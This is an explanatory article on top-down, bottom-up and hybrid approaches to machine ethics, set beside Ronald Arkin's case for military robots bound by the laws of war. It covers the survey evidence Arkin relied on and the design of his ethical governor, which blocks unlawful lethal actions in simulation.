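# Top-down and bottom-up machine ethics, and the ethical governor for military robots

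## What do "top-down" and "bottom-up" mean in machine ethics?

Machine ethics is the study and design of machines that take moral considerations into account when they act. Researchers classify these designs by where the morality comes from. In a top-down approach, designers write moral rules or a moral theory into the machine, which applies them to cases. In a bottom-up approach, the machine acquires moral behaviour from examples, feedback or experience, without being given the rules. A hybrid approach combines written rules with learned parts. The best-known top-down system is the ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin built at the Georgia Institute of Technology with US Army funding and demonstrated in simulation in 2009. This separate component checks each use of lethal force a military robot proposes against coded laws of war, and blocks any that would violate them.

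### What the field set out to do

The philosopher of science Colin Allen, Wendell Wallach of Yale's bioethics centre and the consultant Iva Smit argued in *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006) that complex machines need to make some moral distinctions themselves. Separate teams build the parts of such a machine, and sometimes nobody understands how the whole will respond to a new situation. If designers cannot list the situations in advance, they cannot decide in advance what the machine should do in each. Their example is Allen's own drive from Texas to California, when he tried to buy fuel with a credit card. The card company's computer registered a purchase almost 2,000 miles from home, with none along the way, and flagged his account. A phone call fixed it, but a similar refusal by an automated medical system would be more serious for someone who needs an operation.

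In *Artificial Morality*, Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005) made it a principal goal to design machines that act *as if* they were moral agents. They wanted machines to behave in ways people could accept, a goal that leaves open whether a machine could ever be conscious or have free will.

### What people program and what the machine learns

Top-down design starts from a text or theory, such as the Ten Commandments or utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good in total. The designer encodes it, and the program uses it to rank the available actions or rule some out. A familiar example comes from Isaac Asimov's stories, whose robots may not harm a human being or let one come to harm, must obey orders that do not conflict with that law, and must protect themselves unless this conflicts with either law. Many of the stories are about the trouble these laws cause,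 for instance when two people give a robot conflicting orders.

As Allen and his co-authors noted in 2006, an engineer may see moral rules as just one more set of constraints on a program, which leaves only practical questions. Should the constraints be specific ("Obey posted speed limits") or abstract ("Never cause harm to a human being")? Should they be hard, so that the machine never breaks them, or soft, so that it may stretch them to pursue other goals? The result would be what Allen and his colleagues called "bounded morality", in which the machine behaves inoffensively as long as every situation it meets fits the constraints its designers predicted, a condition that matters a great deal for a weapon.

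In an interview in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen (2010) said that written rules make moral commitments explicit and can be used afterwards to explain a decision. But he said it is hard to write rules specific enough to apply without ambiguity in all circumstances. Some rules also open what he and Wallach called a "computational black hole", because no machine could gather and process all the information they require. For example, a utilitarian program that adds up the consequences of an act needs a point at which to stop, and utilitarianism doesn't provide one. Wallach (2007) pointed out a different weakness in systems of duties, which is that the duties conflict and somebody has to decide which one gives way.

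In a bottom-up design, the machine tries out courses of action, receives a reward for the praiseworthy ones, and adjusts. Wallach (2009) described this approach in *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, using the moral education of children as the model. Other techniques borrow from evolution, such as genetic algorithms, which generate many variants of a program, keep those that score best and vary them again. Such systems can respond to new situations on limited information, which Allen counted as a strength. However, once they become complex, it is often unclear why a particular outcome occurred. Allen and his co-authors also worried in 2006 that the moral training of human beings is itself unreliable, so there is little reason to expect better results from training machines.

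Despite its name, a bottom-up system gets its moral standard from people, who choose the examples or decide what earns a reward. Wallach raised this difficulty in a December 2006 lecture, published in 2007, when he wondered how a designer would specify the survival of the "most moral". A top-down designer has to state the standard openly, whereas a bottom-up designer can leave it implicit in the data, which is easier to do but much harder to inspect.

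Success therefore means something different for top-down and bottom-up systems, as Allen, Smit and Wallach stressed in their 2005 paper. With a top-down system, an examiner can check case by case whether the behaviour follows from the rules, though this doesn't show whether the rules are right. A bottom-up system has no written rules to check against, so the examiner has to compare its behaviour with an outside standard, usually human judgement. Allen and two other colleagues proposed a Moral Turing Test, in which an interrogator reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one performed by a human and one by a machine, with every identifying detail removed. The machine fails if the interrogator picks it out more often than chance would allow. The three noted that a machine that passes is only as good as the people it resembles, which may be too low a bar.

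*Moral Machines* (2009), by Wallach and Allen, favours hybrids modelled on Aristotle's idea of virtue. *Merging Top-Down and Bottom-Up* (2009), the book's chapter on the subject, explains that this model fits because people can describe honesty or courage explicitly but acquire these traits through practice. In the 2010 interview, Allen sketched a machine version. A trained, reactive layer supplies sound first responses. The system then evaluates the outcome against explicit principles and, if it finds that it has harmed someone, retrains its reactions or revises the principles. Allen called building this "a very hard problem" and perhaps the point where the whole project becomes science fiction.

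The terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" are still used, although the techniques of AI have changed since they were introduced. AI researchers now discuss much of the same problem as "value alignment", which means getting an AI system to pursue what people value. Wallach recalled in a talk that when he first heard the computer scientist Stuart Russell use the term, Russell thought that machines could learn human values by observing human behaviour. He said he told Russell that this sounded like a bottom-up approach to machine ethics, and that Russell had no idea what he was talking about. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) distinguish teaching machines what people prefer from teaching them defensible ethical principles, and they link this distinction to the older terms.

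### A patient refuses her medicine

For years, Wallach has used the example of a robot that brings medicine to an elderly person at home three or four times a day and must decide what to do when the patient refuses it. Yale Scientific, a student magazine that profiled his work, presented this as a situation designers can foresee and program for directly. In his talk, Wallach was more guarded, calling the problem simple on one level but not necessarily simple to solve in full.

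Suppose the patient, a woman of eighty who lives alone, refuses her evening tablets. A top-down designer might write this rule: if the patient refuses, wait thirty minutes and offer again; after a second refusal, call the nurse; never use force. Anyone can read the rule and object to it before the robot enters the house, and if something goes wrong, the robot's log will show which clause applied. But if she refuses because the noon tablets made her vomit, the robot will still offer the evening tablets again half an hour later. The designer can add clauses for nausea, for a patient who says she has already taken her dose, and for drugs that cannot wait half an hour. Other clauses would depend on conditions that have no obvious test. For example, a patient with a clear mind has a right to refuse treatment, but a confused patient may need help, and the rule would have to tell the robot how to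 distinguish them.

A bottom-up designer instead collects several thousand records of past refusals. Each record holds the drug, the hour, the patient's condition and words, what the nurse did, and whether experienced nurses later thought it was right. The system is trained until its responses match the ones the experienced nurses approved. In the vomiting case, it may well skip the dose and alert the nurse, because good nurses did so in similar cases, even though nobody wrote a rule for it. It will also copy the nurses' failings. If they tended to give up quickly on difficult patients and the reviewers let it pass, the robot will do the same. If a daughter asks why her mother didn't get her heart medicine, the best available answer may be that the case resembled earlier ones.

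In a hybrid design, the trained part proposes a response and a few written rules limit it: never hold the patient down, never hide a tablet in her food, always call the nurse when she misses a drug on a short list. Within those limits the robot can respond to nausea or a bad mood in ways that no rule covers. A nurse reviews the difficult evenings, and her corrections become new training data. Van Rysewyk's *A hybrid bottom-up and top-down approach to machine medical ethics* describes a design of this general type, which combines explicit ethical theories with reasoning from earlier cases, and reports trying it in simulated clinical situations. A hybrid keeps some weaknesses of its parts. For example, the rule about missed drugs works only if the robot registers that the patient missed one, so it fails if the robot records a tablet as swallowed when it is still under her tongue.

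The written rules in this hybrid apply before the robot acts, whereas Allen's self-evaluation comes afterward. When asked in 2010 whether his idea resembled Arkin's governor, Allen said it was closer to another part of Arkin's design, the "ethical adaptor", which tightens the constraints after a violation. He also saw a larger difference, which was that Arkin treated the rules, such as the Geneva Conventions, as known and fixed, with no room for the machine to interpret or revise them.

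### Safe by design, or reasoning about ethics?

The philosopher James Moor proposed a classification, still used in the field, that centres on the difference between behaving ethically and representing ethics. Moor (2009), in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, calls any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, an ethical impact agent. His example is the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of child jockeys but have no ethics inside them. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, typically safety or security, built into its design. One example is a bank's cash machine, which pays out the right sum and refuses to overdraw an account. It treats customers honestly, in a sense, but nothing in it represents honesty. Another is an aircraft with a device that warns the pilot when the ground is near.

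An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes ethical information about many kinds of situations, works out what to do, and can find reasonable resolutions when principles conflict. Moor thought research should aim for this kind of agent. He ranked it below the full ethical agent, which also has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about something) and free will. The standard example of a full ethical agent is a normal adult human. Moor saw no need to settle whether a robot could ever be one.

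Moor's classification does not match the division between top-down and bottom-up. He allowed that an explicit agent might get its ethics from a large hand-written program, from training a neural network, or from running a genetic algorithm. A written rule does not by itself make a machine explicit in his sense, since a cash machine's withdrawal limit is a written rule. The ethical governor falls somewhere between a cash machine and an explicit agent. Its constraints represent actual legal prohibitions, unlike a withdrawal limit, but blocking an action that breaks a fixed constraint requires much less than working out what to do when principles conflict.

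The lower levels may be enough for safety. An industrial robot that halts when someone opens the gate to its cage protects people without any representation of harm. Wallach and Allen's related term "operational morality" covers machines whose designers have largely made the moral decisions. Allen said that this generally suits relatively closed environments where the machine has few options. In more open settings, such as a battlefield, the machine has to detect the morally relevant features of a situation and choose accordingly, which he and Wallach called "functional morality".

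### The law that the governor encodes

The laws of war, or international humanitarian law, are the rules on how wars may be fought. The main treaties are the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977, and much of their content also binds states as customary law. These laws bind the people who fight, whatever weapon they use.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. A patrol under fire from a farmhouse may shoot at the gunman in the window but not at the family running out of the back door. A civilian who picks up a rifle and joins the fight loses this protection while he takes part.

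The rule of proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. If a single sniper is firing from the roof of an apartment block with forty residents inside, a bomb that destroys the building would almost certainly break the rule. The same bomb on an enemy headquarters where one civilian cleaner is at work might well be lawful. Legality depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand. No treaty specifies how many civilian deaths a given military gain can justify.

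Military necessity means that an act of war must be needed to achieve a legitimate military aim. An army may blow up a bridge that enemy tanks are about to cross, but it may not burn down a captured town to punish the inhabitants. Necessity also does not excuse breaking the other rules of war. For example, a commander who cannot spare any guards still may not shoot his prisoners. Arkin's prototype uses "military necessity" much more narrowly, for a score from 1 to 5 given to a target.

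It is also illegal to attack a fighter who is surrendering or too badly wounded to defend himself. If a man drops his weapon and raises his hands, a soldier aiming at him must hold fire. The surrendering man loses this protection if he reaches for a grenade or tries to escape. A person's legal status can therefore change twice in a few seconds, even if his location and uniform stay the same.

Rules of engagement are a commander's orders on when force may be used in a given mission. They must stay within the laws of war and are often stricter. Soldiers at a checkpoint may have orders to fire only on someone who is attacking them, or a commander may forbid air strikes within 500 metres of a hospital even where the law would permit one. Orders like these can resemble the posted speed limit in Allen's example, because they give a distance to measure or a condition to check, while proportionality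 seems closer to "never cause harm".

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Defense Department has used a similar definition since 2012. A loitering munition is autonomous if it circles over an area, detects the signal of an enemy radar and dives on it without human approval. A Predator drone is not autonomous when a pilot watches a video feed and decides when to fire, even if software does much of the flying. The person who launches an autonomous weapon can apply the laws of war to what he knows at launch, but only the machine can detect later changes, such as a school bus parking next to the radar.

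## Why did Ronald Arkin want robots to carry the laws of war?

Arkin wanted the weapon itself to hold fire when a school bus pulls up. He traced this goal to 2004, when he attended the first international symposium on roboethics and learned about the Geneva Conventions. In *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (2017), an interview with Yueh-Hsuan Weng, he said that roboticists of his generation had finally begun to succeed and their machines were leaving the laboratory. He decided that he was partly responsible for the consequences.

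In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, an article that condenses his 2009 book, Arkin assumed that wars would continue and that armies would eventually fight them with autonomous robots. He hoped nobody would ever need such machines but thought this unlikely. He asked whether they could obey the laws of war as well as soldiers do, or better, and he had six reasons for thinking they could do better.

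The first reason Arkin gave was that a robot doesn't have to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who waits to see whether an approaching car will stop may die if the driver is a suicide bomber, so he has a reason to shoot early. If a robot waits and the car explodes, the army loses a robot. Designers can also leave out the fear and anger that lead soldiers to commit crimes. They can also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information into a story they already believe. Arkin thought this was one reason the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

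Arkin also expected robots to have better sensors than soldiers, such as radar that works through walls, and to combine data from many sources faster than a person could. He thought robots in a mixed unit could watch the soldiers and report violations, and that their presence alone might improve how the soldiers behaved.

Arkin didn't expect robots to be perfectly ethical, but he was "convinced that they can perform more ethically than human soldiers". In the same article, he called this a hypothesis and wrote that it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed. He had evidence for his finding about soldiers, but his forecast about robots rested mostly on engineering expectations.

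### The 2006 survey of troops in Iraq

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers was an Army survey, published as *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). A small team under Colonel Carl Castro, a military psychiatry researcher, went to Iraq between August and October 2006 and collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. Three earlier teams had studied the troops' mental health. Harben (2007) explained in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* that commanders in Iraq had asked this team to look at ethical behaviour as well, so that they could improve training.

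About 10% of the troops reported mistreating civilians, which meant damaging property without need or hitting or kicking someone. Those with high levels of anger, those who had seen heavy combat and those who screened positive for a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to report this. The advocacy group Human Rights First listed the shares of soldiers and Marines who agreed with some of the other statements:

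| Statement | Soldiers | Marines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| All non-combatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Torture should be allowed to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Torture should be allowed to get information about insurgents | 36% | 39% |
| I would risk my own safety to help a non-combatant in danger | 25% | 24% |
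| I would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 55% | 40% |

Arkin also noted that 28% of soldiers and 31% of Marines had faced ethical situations they did not know how to respond to, despite ethics training. He concluded that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to follow the laws of war amid the horror of battle.

### What the survey can support

Many of these figures measure attitudes, and a soldier who agrees that torture should be allowed has not necessarily tortured anyone. Major General Gale Pollock, the Army's acting surgeon general, said when she presented the results that good leadership had kept the troops from acting on such thoughts (Wood, 2007, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*). That may be true of torture, but the 10% who admitted to mistreating civilians were describing things they had done.

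Officials told the Associated Press that they had surveyed the units exposed to the most combat, so the percentages do not describe all American troops in Iraq. The survey was anonymous, which makes it easier to admit a crime, but some of the guilty will still have denied it, and nobody checked the answers against other records.

*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives 44% rather than 55% as the share of the 1,320 soldiers who would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. It also puts unnecessary property damage alone at 13% of soldiers, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 10% for damage and violence together. These discrepancies don't change the general picture, but they make it unwise to treat any single figure as a precise measure of how soldiers behave.

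A bigger problem for Arkin is that the survey's published questions on conduct cover insults, theft, property damage, blows and bending the rules of engagement, but on killing they cover only whether a soldier would report it. The governor is meant to stop unlawful shots, and the survey provides no rate of unlawful shots for a robot to beat. Arkin also cited an older study of Vietnam veterans, in which every man in heavy combat and a third of those in moderate combat had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of non-combatants. But those figures combine witnesses with participants. The evidence shows that soldiers under stress often mistreat civilians, but not how often they kill them unlawfully.

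### An Army contract, and a second survey

The US Army Research Office paid for Arkin's project, which his team described as a three-year effort. Arkin gave it a tenth of his time, and it also supported three half-time graduate students and one undergraduate. His final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), set out two aims. The first was to find out what different groups thought about robots that kill, and the second was to build an artificial "conscience" that would limit a robot's actions according to the laws of war and the rules of engagement. He also wanted the system to warn commanders about the ethical consequences of their tactical decisions, and to make clear who was accountable when a robot killed.

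For the first aim, Moshkina and Arkin's *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* reports an online survey of robotics researchers, policymakers, military personnel and the general public that closed in October 2007. The typical respondent was an educated American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, and only 11% of the sample were women. The results are therefore weak evidence of public opinion as a whole, though one might expect such people to be fairly favorable toward military robots.

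Survey respondents accepted a human soldier more readily than a robot under a soldier's control, and were much less willing to accept an autonomous robot. Fifty-six percent found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life in open warfare or covert operations, and 69% thought robots would make wars easier to start. Respondents considered reconnaissance the best use for robots and crowd control the worst.

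Two survey answers bear directly on Arkin's hypothesis. Of the respondents, 66% wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, though people with military experience and policymakers were more inclined to favour the same standard for both. And 59% thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical.

### Which soldier should the robot beat?

Opponents of autonomous weapons object that an average soldier, frightened and angry after months of combat, is too low a standard. The law permits no war crimes, so it isn't enough for a machine to commit fewer than soldiers do. Armies can also improve their soldiers' conduct, and Warner and colleagues have some evidence of this.

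After a second survey in 2007 showed no improvement in conduct, an American general in Iraq ordered ethics training for his whole division. Officers led sessions of 60 to 90 minutes in which they showed their men clips from war films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and discussed what the soldiers in them should have done. Warner's team compared 397 soldiers from one brigade who had answered the 2007 survey with 421 questioned about three months after the training. The share who admitted damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6% to 5.0%. Hitting and kicking fell from 6.1% to 3.3%, a drop that could be due to chance. The share willing to report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person rose from 41.6% to 64.4%.

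The study had no control group, and officers had recently told the second group of soldiers what the right answers were, so some of the improvement may reflect only what soldiers were willing to write down. But the second group had also seen more death and fired their weapons more often. Heavy combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct in the study, so one would have expected their answers to be worse. If about an hour of discussion can change behaviour even half this much, the standard the robot has to meet depends on how well an army trains its people.

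Autonomous robots can also be compared with a soldier who operates an armed robot from a safe distance. He doesn't need to shoot first to save his own life, and he can use the same sensors as an autonomous robot, so some of Arkin's reasons favour robots in general without favouring autonomy. Against remote control, Arkin pointed to reports that blamed a drone crew for civilian deaths in Afghanistan, and he worried that distance leads to "numbed killing", in which operators stop thinking of the people on the screen as people. This is a serious argument, but it is separate from the one about frightened men in a street in Iraq.

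Arkin told Weng that armies should use his robots only in narrow situations, such as clearing a building or countering a sniper, and only in high-intensity combat or wars between states. He explicitly excluded modern counter-insurgency. His best evidence of human misconduct, though, comes from Iraq in 2006, which was a counter-insurgency. Soldiers may behave as badly in a war between states, but he would need other data to show it.

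### The soldier who refuses

In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argued that human emotion both protects and endangers civilians. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and a dictator with robots would not have to worry about his army turning against him. The best-known American soldier who intervened to protect civilians is Hugh Thompson, the helicopter pilot who landed between American troops and Vietnamese villagers during the My Lai massacre in 1968.

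The Iraq surveys contain some evidence of the same behaviour. Of the 397 soldiers in the "before" group used by Warner's team, 34 said they had seen a member of their unit brutalise or mistreat a non-combatant, and 20 said they had stopped one from doing so. Arkin also cited a claim that only 15% of 400 American infantrymen interviewed in the Second World War had fired at the enemy, a figure historians have since challenged. He used it to show how hard it is to turn people into effective fighters. But if soldiers really are that reluctant to kill, their reluctance also protects civilians, and a robot wouldn't share it.

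Arkin replies that a robot can refuse too. The governor blocks a shot that breaks a constraint, and it doesn't fear a court martial or the contempt of its comrades. This is an advantage over the many soldiers who told the Army that they would not report a killing. However, Arkin's design lets a human operator override the governor and have the robot fire anyway. The governor also blocks only what its constraints cover, and the army that gives the orders writes the constraints. Arkin's list of the causes of war crimes includes unclear orders and pressure from above for a high body count, which would remain if robots replaced soldiers. He also wrote that genocidal thinking and revenge are alien to artificial intelligence. That seems right about the robot, but a government with such motives could remove the constraints.

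### Waiting until the robots are good enough

Critics such as the British roboticist Noel Sharkey also objected that the comparison assumes abilities that no robot had, especially the ability to tell a civilian from a fighter. Arkin later acknowledged this. His 2007 technical report ended with a list of "daunting problems", which Schneier reproduced in the blog post *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*. The list's four entries include translating treaties into a form that machines can use, but not target discrimination. The version in the later article adds a fifth, perception good enough to distinguish combatants from non-combatants. The governor cannot supply this ability because it relies on the output of the robot's sensors and classifiers.

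Arkin's hypothesis was about future robots, so he could accept this objection and still defend the research. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for national moratoria on lethal autonomous robots. That year, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. He opposed the immediate permanent ban that Human Rights Watch wanted, because it would also rule out machines that might one day kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. The disagreement is partly about whether robots could ever meet the standard, and partly about whether it would be acceptable for a machine to decide to kill even if they did.

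By 2017 Arkin had told Weng that the governor was a proof of concept he had never intended for the field, though he hoped others would adopt its core ideas. In 2019 he signed *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation* with six other researchers, including Stuart Russell, who had campaigned for a ban. They proposed a time-limited moratorium on developing, deploying, transferring and using autonomous weapons that target people, with possible exceptions for some classes of weapon.

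## How does the ethical governor decide whether a weapon may be fired?

The ethical governor sits between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the motors and weapons that carry them out. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a version that ran in simulation. The name comes from James Watt's steam engine governor, which let in less steam when the engine ran too fast.

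Arkin envisioned robots with two layers of control. A planning layer plans the mission as a whole, and a reactive layer turns sensor readings into immediate actions. If the reactive layer proposes to fire a missile at a truck, the proposal goes to the governor before it reaches the missile. The team called this check "a second opinion". The governor can request a new plan from the planning layer, but it doesn't depend on that layer, so engineers could also attach it to a robot with only a reactive layer.

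### The governor's task in symbols

Let P be the set of all responses the robot could make, and let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the response it proposes in the current situation. Let U be the set of unethical lethal responses, which is a subset of P. Arkin's team required that, for every response the robot actually carries out,

ρ ∉ U

In words, no action that leaves the governor may be an unethical use of lethal force. One can write the governor as a function G that meets this requirement:

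- G(ρ) = ρ, if ρ is not in U
- G(ρ) = ∅, if ρ is in U

The symbol ∅ stands for the null response, meaning the robot doesn't fire. Non-lethal actions pass through unchanged, because U contains only lethal ones. In a later overview, *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner also let the governor replace a forbidden response with an acceptable one. Whenever the governor steps in, it reports the broken constraint to the planning layer and warns the operator.

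In practice a response belongs to U if it fails one of the governor's checks, so the guarantee is no more reliable than those checks.

### How a law becomes a constraint

Each constraint is a small record that the software can look up. The team's example comes from the legal protection of cultural property:

| Field | What it is for | The cultural-property rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type | Marks the constraint as a prohibition or an obligation | Prohibition |
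| Origin | Names the source of the rule | Laws of war |
| Activity | Switches the constraint on or off for a mission | Active |
| Brief description | Gives people a short label | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | Gives people the rule in ordinary language | No attacks on cultural property, including buildings for religion, art or science |
| Logical form | States the condition that the software tests | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

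The format also has a field for the constraint's legal class, such as proportionality or discrimination, which sets the order in which the software applies the constraints. The governor uses the origin and the two descriptions to show an operator why it blocked a shot, but they don't affect the decision. Allen described this ability to explain decisions as the advantage of written rules.

The logical form of a prohibition describes the forbidden situation, so the governor must block the shot if both halves of the cultural-property condition are true. The law in the "full description" field forbids attacks on the building, but the coded version forbids attacks on anyone close to it. The coded version would therefore also protect three gunmen standing beside a museum wall, whom a soldier with a rifle might lawfully shoot. The formula doesn't specify how close counts as "within proximity". Somebody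 has to choose that distance, which is set in a different part of the program.

An obligation has the same format as a prohibition but requires an action instead of forbidding one. For example, one obligation in the prototype is to engage enemy convoys. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement, since the laws of war restrict whom soldiers may attack but don't require them to attack anyone. Rules of engagement can also include prohibitions, such as a ban on engaging enemy units outside the mission's boundaries.

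The ethical governor stores its constraints in two databases. Long-term memory holds those from the laws of war, which apply to every mission and rarely change. Changing this database requires "two-key" permission, a safeguard also used for nuclear weapons, so no one person can do it alone. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission, so a commander can change them without altering the constraints from the laws of war.

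The prototype used propositional logic, which only combines true-or-false statements with words such as "and", "or" and "not". The original design also allowed for deontic logic, which has special symbols for "it is obligatory that" and "it is permitted that". The prototype doesn't need these symbols because the "type" field already marks each rule as a prohibition or an obligation, and the program treats the two differently. Arkin told Robohub that the logic "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases". That is a reasonable description of a rule about hospitals, which is difficult to apply mostly because the system has to know where the hospitals are.

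### From sensor readings to true or false

The governor evaluates a formula such as TargetDiscriminated using data from the robot's perception system. The design assumes that this system gives every relevant object a pair (p, λ), where p is a class, such as combatant or non-combatant, and λ (lambda) is the degree of certainty that the object belongs to it. Before the mission, people set a threshold τ (tau) for each class. If the threshold for combatants is 0.95 and the system gives a certainty of 0.8 that a man with a long object on his shoulder is a combatant, the governor may not allow an attack on him. The robot could then move to get a better view. The design also lets it consult the US military's information network for other intelligence about the target, though in 2009 the team had not settled on a method for combining that intelligence with the robot's own readings.

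In the prototype, a module called the evidence generator takes in the sensor data, the proposed action, the mission's boundaries and any available outside information, and converts them into logical assertions such as "the target is within a kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It posts these on an evidence blackboard, a shared store that the rest of the governor reads. A second module fetches the active constraints from both databases, and an interpreter written in the programming language Lisp tests them against the assertions on the blackboard.

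The governor rebuilds the blackboard every time the robot proposes an action, so a decision to fire does not carry over to the next proposal. The man in the first section who drops his weapon and raises his hands therefore gains protection as soon as the perception system detects his surrender. This depends on accurate target discrimination, which Arkin's team called "a major assumption of this research".

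Turning evidence into true or false has a further weakness, because propositional logic has no value for "unknown". If a hospital is missing from the map and the sensors don't recognise it, no assertion about a medical facility reaches the blackboard. The prohibition then presumably comes out false, just as it would if there were no hospital. A missing constraint has the same effect. Suppose an enemy convoy stops on a dam, which has special protection in the laws of war because a flood could drown people downstream. If nobody has written a constraint for dams, nothing in the list forbids the attack.

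### The firing condition

The team set out its algorithm as a series of nested tests. They reduce to one condition, with the robot allowed to fire only if the whole expression is true:

A ∧ (λ ≥ τ) ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ F₂ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ O₂ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ S

The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not".

- A is true if the robot has authority to use lethal force, a military necessity exists and a human being has accepted responsibility.
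- λ ≥ τ means that the target's classification is certain enough for this mission.
- F₁ to Fₘ are the active prohibitions. Every one of them must be false.
- O₁ to Oₙ are the active obligations. At least one of them must be true.
- S is true if the proportionality search, described below, finds an acceptable weapon and a place to release it.

Because "and" joins the five parts, the governor blocks the shot if any one of them fails. It tests the prohibitions before the obligations, so an order to destroy convoys never outweighs the ban on attacking a hospital. The designers made every prohibition absolute, which settled in advance the conflicts between duties that worried Wallach.

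The robot may fire only if it has an obligation to do so. Soldiers' rules usually tell them when they *may* fire, but Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argued in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that permission alone is inadequate for a robot. They wanted people to list, before each mission, the kinds of target the robot has to attack. If the list is empty, the robot cannot fire. If it does fire, investigators can identify the obligation that required it and the person who approved that obligation.

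When the governor blocks a shot, the lethality permitter, which controls access to the weapons, removes the lethal part of the action. If the shot is prohibited because the target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor reclassifies him as a non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner. If another prohibition applies, the robot reports it, replans and continues its mission. If there is no obligation to fire, the robot simply continues its mission.

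### Choosing the weapon and where to release it

A target may pass all the other tests even though the robot cannot attack it without killing many civilians. To handle such cases, the governor has a collateral damage estimator, which searches through the available weapons and the positions from which the robot could release them.

The team based the search on the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention. The older principle of double effect excuses the deaths of innocent people if the attacker foresaw but did not intend them, as long as the harm is proportionate. Walzer added that the attacker must try to reduce those deaths. A pilot who bombs a bridge without aiming at the houses beside it satisfies the older principle if the harm is proportionate. Under Walzer's principle, he must also consider whether he could approach from a direction that is safer for the residents.

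The search takes these steps:

1. Choose the most effective weapon for this target, its military necessity and the setting.
2. List the release positions from which this weapon would destroy the target, and test each one against the prohibitions again. Discard any position that breaks one.
3. For each remaining position, estimate what the team called "carnage", and keep the position with the least.
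4. Look up whether this much harm is acceptable for a target of this importance. If it is, return the weapon and the position.
5. If it isn't, or if no position survived the second step, choose a less effective weapon and start again from step 2. If no weapon is left, return failure, and the governor blocks the shot.

The governor checks the prohibitions twice because a bomb can damage things far from its target. A convoy may be well outside the area around a hospital, and so pass the first check, but the blast would still reach the hospital.

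Carnage combines damage to buildings with the expected casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly troops. The team gave no formula for weighing one against another. To estimate them, the program uses a table of weapon effects. The prototype's simulated aircraft could carry a chain gun, Hellfire missiles and two kinds of 500-pound bomb, the GBU-12 and the GBU-38. These are the values that the team made up for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

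| Weapon | Effectiveness against the convoy | Radius of harm to fighters | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of damage to buildings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

For every weapon, the civilian radius is twice the radius for fighters. This in effect adds a margin of caution, because the program counts a civilian as a possible casualty at a distance where it would not assume that a soldier would be killed.

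The fourth step uses a second table. The program sorts the expected collateral damage into four levels (none, low, medium and high), and the table sets the highest level it accepts for each score of military necessity:

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage allowed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

The team described these values as hypothetical and did not define how many deaths make "low" or "high" damage. Scores 3 and 4 have the same limit, so the table allows the same attacks at either score. At a score of 5 the table sets no limit, so only the prohibitions can rule out a weapon or position. How the program uses the table does not show whether any such table could replace the legal rule of proportionality.

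Suppose a convoy stops 1,500 feet west of a farmhouse where a family of four lives. The search starts with the GBU-12. A direct hit would leave the farmhouse standing, since it is outside the 500-foot radius, but the family would be inside the 2,000-foot radius for civilians, so the program tries other positions. If the bomb lands 600 feet further west, the convoy is still within the 1,000-foot radius for fighters and the family is 2,100 feet from the explosion. If nothing else is nearby, the expected civilian harm is zero and the governor allows the strike even for a target of necessity 1.

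If the house is only 800 feet from the convoy, no such position exists. The bomb can land at most 1,000 feet west of the trucks, which is 1,800 feet from the family. If four possible deaths count as low damage, the table rules out the bomb for a target of necessity 1, and the governor then considers the Hellfire. Its civilian radius is 20 feet, so the missile would not harm the family, and the governor allows it despite its poor chance of destroying the convoy.

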